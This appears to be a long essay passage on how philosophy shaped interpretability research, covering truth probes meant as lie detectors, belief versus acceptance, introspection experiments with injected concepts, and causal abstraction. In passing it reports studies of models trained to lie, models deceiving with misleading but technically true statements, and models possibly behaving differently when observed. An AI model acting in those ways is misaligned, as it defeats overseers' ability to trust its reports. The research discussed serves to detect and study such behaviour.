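Belief is a more ambitious target for probes than grammatical number. Researchers who want to catch a model lying have to find out what it believes, and several have tried to do so with probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, described their project as extracting a model's internal belief. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) gives the details of the set-up. Azaria and Mitchell fed true and false statements on six topics to two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded the activations at five of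 the 32 layers, from the middle to the last. For each layer, they trained a small network with three hidden layers to predict whether a statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning about a single subject. The networks did well on the topics they had not been trained on. By Harding's criteria, this was evidence that the activations carry information about truth, but it did not show that the models used that information.

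The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested the claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). With access to Azaria and Mitchell's code and data, they ran the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The data included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones, such as "Penguins cannot fly", so they added some. As they report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about as good as guessing. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

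They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels. It searches for a way to read probabilities from the activations so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as a rational person's would. This method also failed to generalise.

Levinstein and Herrmann then argued that better data might not be enough. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept, that most Westerners believe, and that are easy to verify online, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. The method of Burns and colleagues has the same problem, because the beliefs of most Westerners, or a description of an imaginary world, can be roughly as consistent as the truth.

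Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied, in effect, with *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which tested probes on negated statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Their simplest probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. They also tested whether a model uses the candidate direction, which Azaria and Mitchell had not done. They asked the model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along that direction, and checked whether the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed accordingly. But the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements, even when both were about cities. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models have no single feature for truth.

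*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that models represent truth along two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements of every kind. A "polarity-sensitive" direction also separates them, but points the opposite way for negated statements. A simplified example shows how this could have misled the earlier probes. Suppose each statement has a reading of 1 or −1 along each direction, with the general reading written first.

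| Statement | Activations | Probe trained on affirmative statements, direction (1, 1) | Probe trained on all four, direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones, but it can't do the same for negated statements. If the second coordinates were larger than the first, it would misclassify every negated statement. Training on both kinds cancels out the second coordinate and leaves the general direction. The example can't fully explain why probes fail on negation, since Azaria and Mitchell's probe is not restricted to one direction and still failed after some training on negated sentences.

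### Truth probes in 2026

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a problem beyond negation. It tested several probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered forms of the original statements and concluded that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance". If so, a probe that handles "not" correctly may still fail on a statement that looks unlike its training data, the case where a lie detector would be most useful.

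Anyone proposing a probe also has to show that it beats asking the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models to lie and then asked them to classify their own statements as truthful or not. The average score was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best technique the researchers found was to train the model to be more honest before asking it, which raised the score to 0.88.

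Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. The philosopher Berger (2026) ran his own experiments for *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Researchers still use the 2023 probe. *LUMOS* (October 2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each answer for truthfulness and picking the highest. Descriptions of the probe have also come to use more mental vocabulary. Azaria and Mitchell called their method "Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations", or SAPLMA. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) expands the acronym as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations" and credits the method with showing that models often possess a form of self-awareness, although the original experiment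 was not about self-awareness.

### How much did the philosophers change?

Williams and colleagues say that the philosophers' critique directly informed Marks and Tegmark's datasets and interventions, and Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar claim about their own influence. Both claims come from people with an interest in showing that philosophers had an influence. But Bürger and colleagues also credit Levinstein and Herrmann with demonstrating the failure on negated sentences, and use two directions to try to explain it, so philosophers did change the course of these experiments.

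But they did it mainly by running an experiment, in which they added "not" to a list of sentences. That may take a logician's habits, but it doesn't require a theory of belief. The demand for evidence of use was sound, though Harding notes that many language researchers were already intervening on activations for similar reasons. The most philosophical objection, that negated sentences can't distinguish what is true from what scientists accept, has had the least effect. "Penguins cannot fly", for example, is both. Separating the two would require statements that scientists get wrong and the model gets right, and nobody could label those with confidence.

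### Four standards for belief

After criticising other people's probes, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for the representations a better probe should look for. The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Standard | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Other properties coincide with truth on any usable test |
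| Coherence | It gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings | Many things besides belief are coherent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across different subjects | The direction of truth seemed to vary even within one subject |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Nobody knows the model's overall method, so it is hard to say what a belief should change |

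Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work. Economists can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every activation in the model. For example, a model might advise someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses this representation when it gives advice.

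Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the models perform so well. They also follow the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can't begin to interpret a speaker without assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Once researchers have a method that works on easy cases, they can use it to look for false beliefs.

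Uniformity is the most questionable of the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not make much use of the fact. A model could therefore come to meet the standard without changing at all, because researchers had invented better tools. That is acceptable in a guide to building probes, but it would be strange in a theory of what belief is.

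### Propositions and attitudes

Belief is one of several mental states that people use to explain each other's behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes in general. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or intention, towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Different attitudes to the same proposition lead to different behaviour. Someone who believes that the house is on fire will call for help, while someone who intends that it be on fire will look for matches. Chalmers challenges the field to achieve "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes over time.

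Describing a model in terms of features tends to obscure how far researchers are from identifying its propositional attitudes, such as belief. An autoencoder might show that the features for "dog", "man" and "bite" are all active, but that list doesn't show how the concepts combine into a proposition. It would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. A truth probe does better because it is applied to a whole statement, but it was built to detect only one kind of attitude.

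Iwan Williams asks whether language models have anything like intentions. One of his candidates comes from an experiment in which a model writing a rhyming couplet represented a possible last word well before reaching it. He found that such states direct the output, can be abstract and can concern words some way ahead. The evidence for commitment was weaker, because a rival rhyme kept influencing the line after the model had apparently settled on another. He concluded that if these are intentions, they differ from ours. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that sensible people also keep a fallback in mind while carrying out a plan, though it is hard to decide between the two views from one couplet.

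### Do probes find belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede think the search for beliefs has the same weakness. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other assumptions, as a belief would. But she would not rely on his innocence outside court, for example when deciding whether to let him look after her savings. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

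A state of acceptance in a language model could therefore pass much of Herrmann and Levinstein's test. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are far too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief. They also worry that researchers find the concepts they already had in mind. In work on a model trained to play the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the board by black and white or relative to the player whose turn it was.

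They also raise a weaker objection, suggesting that a truth "subspace" with two directions would be quite unlike anything in human mental life. But the two directions are a fact about the vehicle, and a complicated vehicle can have a simple content. If we learned that the brain handles negated sentences separately, we wouldn't conclude that people lack beliefs.

Friedman and Duede recommend studying a model's behaviour first, across many contexts, by varying its prompt, tools, earlier conversation, and training or instructions. They take the idea from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who describe research on weakly electric fish. These fish sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. Biologists had been applying signals to the whole fish, but when they watched fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturb only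 a small part of the field. When they applied small, local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

Their example with language models is a study by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and observed related choices, such as whether they picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The researchers then had the models debate or read about the subject and asked again. Both the stated views and the choices shifted significantly. The finding is useful to anyone deploying a model in long conversations, and it didn't require a probe.

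It doesn't settle whether the models believed or accepted what they said, though. Friedman and Duede admit that one can report the results without mentioning belief. They also raise the possibility that a model will behave differently when it detects an observer, which gives researchers a reason to look inside it. The fish example doesn't show that studying behaviour can replace studying mechanisms either, since the biologists watched the hunt and then went back to studying the nervous system.

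The argument also leaves open whether probes could distinguish belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, but their distinction suggests a way to start. Researchers could give a model the same evidence about whether two medicines are safe together, once when it is answering a pub quiz and once when it is advising a patient, and then change the evidence while keeping the setting fixed. The state would look more like belief if the probe's reading changed with the evidence but not the setting, and more like acceptance if it changed with the stakes. The probe would first have to work in both settings, and the results on brittleness give some reason to doubt that it would.

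## Did philosophical distinctions improve experiments on introspection?

According to Williams and colleagues, the first studies of introspection in language models measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. In their account, philosophers then pointed out that a model could make accurate statements without any special access to its own states, experimenters designed tests with this in mind, and philosophers drew a further distinction that changed how to interpret the results. This account is fairly accurate about the later steps but not about the first, because machine-learning researchers had already seen the problem.

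### Accuracy and self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to estimate, before attempting a question, the probability that they could answer it. Their largest model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it could answer a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78 per cent when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

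In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. They scored it by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its average error was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for stating the same probability every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that constant guess.

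A model could do well on either test without knowing anything about itself in particular. Multiplying long numbers is hard for most language models, so someone who had never seen GPT-3 at work could also predict that it would often get such questions wrong. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their models might have learned to judge how hard a question is in general, rather than whether they themselves know the answer.

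They tested this with two models, A and B, of the same size and design but trained on different text. They compared the models' estimates on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average estimate of its chances | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average estimate of its chances | 40.9% | 47.7% |

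Each model gave higher estimates to the questions that it could answer, though only by about 6 percentage points. If the estimates had reflected only general difficulty, both models should have given higher estimates to the same questions. The researchers also trained copies of both models to predict which questions A could answer, and other copies to predict which B could answer. Copies of B were better than copies of A at predicting which questions B could answer (0.87 against 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5), but copies of A had no advantage in predicting which questions A could answer. These results are weak and mixed, but Williams and colleagues are wrong to say that the 2022 studies measured only accuracy.

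### Privileged access

Kadavath and colleagues were looking for what philosophers call "privileged access". People have privileged access to a fact about their own minds if they can learn it in a way that nobody else can. Someone who is silently worrying about her grandmother knows this directly, while her friends have to infer it from her face. People also learn about their own minds from evidence that others could use, as when a man concludes that he must be angry because he keeps slamming doors.

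The philosopher Robert Long pointed out in 2023 that language models have a great deal of outside knowledge about systems like themselves. A model can therefore describe its own abilities correctly using the same kind of knowledge it would use to describe another company's chatbot. Long proposed evaluations that control for this knowledge, and suggested training models to introspect. He developed the idea with the machine-learning researcher Ethan Perez in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). Perez and Long hoped that models could learn something like introspection through training and then apply it to questions about desires or conscious experience. They proposed checking whether a model's reports stay consistent across contexts, comparing them with those of similar models, and using interpretability to corroborate them.

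### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Perez and Long, with seven others, wrote up the experiment that followed in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). *Looking Inward* counts a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. Giving the stronger model all of the first model's training data would be impractical, so the researchers gave it thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

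The questions were about hypothetical behaviour. For example, researchers might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 such examples, then tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training.

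Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted it (36.6 per cent). Each model therefore predicted itself better than the other model did, which can't be explained by one model being better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the gap either.

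In a second experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then asked it again to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the team had not trained it on questions about the change.

The best evidence that the philosophical distinction improved the research is a test in which Llama predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints, or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", would sway its answers. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. An experimenter who measured only Llama's accuracy would have credited it with insight into itself, even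 though a well-informed outsider could predict its behaviour just as well.

The positive results are narrow. Models not trained on the task did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and even trained models could not predict features of long responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model answers by self-simulation, with earlier layers computing the word it would have written and later layers extracting the requested feature, such as the word's second letter. This may not be possible when the response is a whole review.

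### Two stricter tests

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the two models differ. Training each model to predict the other rules out a difference in ability, but not every difference. Llama could learn to predict Llama's behavior more easily because it already makes the same associations between words. A fairer comparison would use a second model that closely resembles the first. When Song, Hu and Mahowald tested what models could report about their own knowledge of language, some smaller models failed to introspect.

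Song, Hu and Mahowald then joined the philosopher Harvey Lederman in arguing about how to define introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had proposed a "thin" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. Both papers discuss temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model that has written something erratic may correctly conclude that its temperature is high, but another model could read the same text and conclude the same. Song and her co-authors therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They need the limit on computation because an outsider with unlimited computing power could work out almost anything about a network.

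This definition excludes the temperature example, but it may exclude too much. Anyone with access to Llama can run it on the original prompt and read the second letter of its response, which is more reliable than prompting Llama to predict that letter and takes about as much computation. If the third party may do this, Binder and colleagues' strongest results don't count as introspection either. Philosophers had made the standard more exact, but experimenters still had to decide what the third party is allowed to do.

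### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to give a model a state that no reader of the conversation could know about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published in October 2025), he injected a concept by steering the model along the difference between its activations for that concept and for neutral text. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. After he injected "poetry", one of Anthropic's Claude models reported something like "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and suggested that it concerned language or perhaps poetry. The models detected injections only some of the time, but rarely claimed to detect one when there was none.

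Lindsey counted a response as introspection only if the model both claimed to detect an injected concept and named it. He took no position on whether the two abilities had the same source. The question matters because injecting the concept of poetry makes a model more likely to write about poetry whether or not it has detected the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to separate two kinds of introspection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Content-agnostic introspection is noticing that something in one's own processing is unusual without access to what it is, while content-sensitive introspection is access to the particular content, such as the concept of poetry. People can have the first without the second, as when they know they have forgotten something but not what.

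They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out garbled and irrelevant responses. The results varied with the layer at which they injected the concept. Qwen detected an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer. The highest figures for Llama were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. In 80 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one.

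Almost 75 per cent of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, they should have made related mistakes, such as guessing "butter" for "milk". They seem instead to have fallen back on common, concrete words.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change Qwen's ability to detect an injection or to name the injected concept without changing the other. In Lindsey's prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When they replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread", Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while detection improved by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. When they instead stopped steering before Qwen began its response, it detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much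 less often for injections at later layers. This is good evidence that Qwen's correct naming depended largely on steering that continued during its response.

It is less clear that the detections are introspection. Steering also made Qwen answer yes to questions whose correct answer was no. At one of the more favourable settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In some later experiments, Lederman and Mahowald used only layers without this problem, where Qwen claimed to detect an injection more often than it made any of the false claims. They interpreted the question about other models differently in an earlier version of the paper.

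Williams and colleagues write that Lederman and Mahowald's work shows that Lindsey's results establish content-agnostic but not content-sensitive introspection. This conclusion is too strong, because Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen and Llama, while Lindsey tested Claude, which may work differently.

### Replies from 2026

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model can have access to content. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It usually denied detecting anything, but when they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. They also measured how much its responses revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. If the concepts were equally common and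 the model always identified them, the answer would be:

log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits

They found 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, about a third of the maximum. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering could have raised the probability of the right concept without the model recognising that concept. Researchers could try to settle this by asking the model to pick, from a list, a concept that they did *not* inject. Steering alone would push the model towards the injected concept, while a model that recognised the concept would avoid it. The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced a test of this kind in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from the automatic influence of memory.

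In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether Lindsey's experiment shows that models can detect changes to their activations. Altering the activations also made the model's state unusual, so a model could have given the same answers by detecting only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Lindsey's result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models also frequently reported injected thoughts in the new trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

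This weakens the claim that the models detect interventions on their activations, but it doesn't show that they lack introspection. A person can know that she is hungry without knowing whether an empty stomach or the smell of bread caused her hunger. Singh and colleagues grant that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, which requires a "second-order" state, one that represents something about another of the system's representations. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It would reliably detect large injections using information that no reader of the conversation has, but we wouldn't say that it was reflecting on itself. Singh and colleagues note that self-simulation could give a model privileged access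 without a second-order state. Behaviour alone may not reveal the difference, so they want researchers to look for a separate monitoring process inside the network.

Singh and colleagues also show that the first distinction has spread unevenly. Three years after Long's warning, researchers were still publishing tests that could be passed without introspection. In a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models had to predict how strongly they held a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt said that it was Rome. The correct answers came from the models' activations, so success looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context. With three possible answers, the classifier was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per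 cent for Gemma, while the models themselves had managed 46 and 48 per cent.

### Would anyone else have drawn these distinctions?

The people who raised the problem in 2022 overlap with those who later tested it. Perez worked on both Kadavath and colleagues' experiments and Binder and colleagues'. Owain Evans co-authored both the arithmetic study and *Looking Inward*, which describes the 2022 research as the closest to its own. These researchers might well have run the later experiment without Long. But philosophers and machine-learning researchers were never entirely separate groups, since Amanda Askell, who helped design Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, has a doctorate in philosophy.

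Psychologists had something close to the content-agnostic idea long before anyone tested it on language models. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour, and Lederman and Mahowald compare their models' guesses about apples to these explanations. Singh and colleagues, who work at a centre for data science, drew their two conditions from research on human metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They also used philosophers' theories of higher-order thought and thanked David Chalmers for comments. Machine-learning researchers separated detection from identification in their scoring at about the same time as Lederman and Mahowald. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, used one set of grading instructions for detection alone and another for detection and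 identification together.

None of the distinctions needed a philosopher to invent it, but philosophers made them harder to overlook and helped turn them into experiments. Nobody could have got the idea of training GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour just from knowing the definition of privileged access, or predicted the apples by reflection alone. This case is therefore better evidence than the exchange over belief for the sort of partnership that Williams and colleagues want, because Long and Lederman worked with experimenters on the tests themselves. But they are only two people, and both chose to learn the methods.

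Philosophers have not settled what introspection is. *Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper, argues that a "lightweight" account that has informed some of the experiments fails to pick out introspection as a distinct ability. On that account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy, roughly how one tends to respond, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies.

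Experimenters can make progress without waiting for agreement if they say exactly what each result would show. Ferrara (2026) does this for his own tests in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. If a model detects a change but can't reconstruct its content better than an outside observer, he concludes only that the model is sensitive to disturbance. Even if the model passes every test, he claims no more than behavioural evidence "consistent with second-order access".

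## What did theories of causation contribute to the mathematics of interpretability?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a complicated network. Philosophers helped write the mathematics. Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford University, has worked on causal abstraction since at least 2021 with Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others. Williams and colleagues say in a footnote that formal philosophical work on causation and explanation partly influenced the framework.

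Researchers can trace every calculation in a network and still not understand how it works. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore ask when an algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes the network, rather than merely matching its outputs.

### Causal models and alignments

The account of explanation comes largely from the philosopher James Woodward, who set out an "interventionist" theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down would not produce a storm, so the barometer does not cause the storm. On this theory, explaining an event means saying what would have made it turn out differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had meanwhile developed a mathematics of interventions, and so had the philosophers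 Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who are better known for algorithms that discover causes from data.

A causal model consists of a list of variables, the values that each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. To intervene on S, we replace its rule with a fixed number. If we set S to 9, the output becomes 12, whatever a and b are. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and rules that come from the weights. In either model, one variable is a direct cause of another if changing it can change the other while everything else stays fixed. Geiger and colleagues cite Woodward for this definition.

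An alignment between the algorithm and the network assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. It can leave some neurons out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the alignment covers, running the network with the intervention and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with it.

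Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish. They relate the first to David Lewis's 1986 discussion of how reliably one thing causes another if we ignore everything else that could make a difference. They relate the merging of values to Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a bird that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if a network treats all activations above 5 alike, "high" is a better description of the cause than "7.3".

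These philosophers contributed in different ways. Woodward's theory specifies what an explanation should provide, and the definitions follow it closely. Geiger and colleagues say only that their operations relate to the ideas of Lewis and Yablo. Those ideas help justify the operations but may not have inspired them. Much of the core mathematics came from outside philosophy. Paul Rubenstein and others published the general condition in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern adapted it to groups of variables in 2019. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) still uses this notion of alignment and credits it to Beckers and Halpern.

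### Swapping values between runs

Setting S to 9 is easy in the algorithm but hard in a network, because nobody knows in advance which activations would represent 9. Researchers therefore use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a "source" input for which S would be 9, such as (4, 5, 6), and copy the activations of the neurons aligned with S. They then run it on the "base" input (1, 2, 3) and paste in the copied activations. If those neurons hold a + b, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

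This is a form of patching in which the algorithm specifies exactly what the output should be after the swap. Any other output would suggest that the neurons hold something else.

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

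With the source input (4, 5, 6), an output of 12 is consistent with the network first adding a and b or first adding b and c. The source input (4, 5, 9) gives different outputs for the two algorithms. Researchers need many swaps because some cannot distinguish between algorithms. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 85 per cent.

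A swap is a weak test if the output should stay the same. The source (0, 3, 8), for example, also makes S equal to 3, so the output should stay at 6, but it would stay at 6 even if the researchers had copied neurons that do nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Icard and two others, applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and focused on swaps that changed the output.

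### When a variable is spread over several neurons

Neurons seldom line up neatly with the variables of an algorithm. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons that each mix S with c:

first neuron = 0.8S − 0.6c

second neuron = 0.6S + 0.8c

output = 0.2 × first + 1.4 × second

The base input gives the activations (0.6, 4.2) and an output of 6. The source input (4, 5, 6) gives (3.6, 10.2) and an output of 15. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source changes the base output to 6.6, and copying only the second changes it to 14.4. Neither swap gives 12, the correct output when S is 9 and c stays at 3, even though the network contains S. To isolate S, researchers can rotate the axes so that one coordinate is S and the other is c. They then replace the first coordinate with 9, leave the second at 3, and convert back to activations.

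first neuron: 0.8 × 9 − 0.6 × 3 = 5.4

second neuron: 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.8

output: 0.2 × 5.4 + 1.4 × 7.8 = 12

The mathematics of Beckers and Halpern did not cover variables that share neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended it by letting researchers first redescribe the activations with any reversible function. The simplest interesting case is a rotation. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting the axes until as many swaps as possible produce the output that the algorithm gives.

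Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, and 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input to supply each of the two intermediate results. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case. When Geiger and others instead trained a network on the task, they could not align the algorithm with groups of neurons, but they could align it with the activations after rotating them.

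### Can any network implement any algorithm?

Researchers chose to use rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. There is some reason to allow more complicated maps, since networks do not always store information along straight lines. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols represent each symbol by a direction and its position in the sequence by the size of the activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

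- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

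Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they grant that the third may fail in theory. The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network give the same answers, so it does not imply that a network that adds also plays chess. Still, under the theorem, the method cannot show how the network gets its answers, which is the method's purpose.

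The addition example shows why. Suppose a network really adds b and c first. No layer loses information, so a, b and c can still be recovered from the activations. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the three numbers, add a and b, and output the sum as S. When researchers replace S with 9, the map has to convert the new values back into activations, and it can produce ones that the later layers turn into 12. The swap then succeeds even though the map, not the network, added a and b.

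The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks to act as maps. On the task with two pairs, their map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and outputs the other name. With the flexible map, it matched the randomly initialised models on 100 per cent of swaps.

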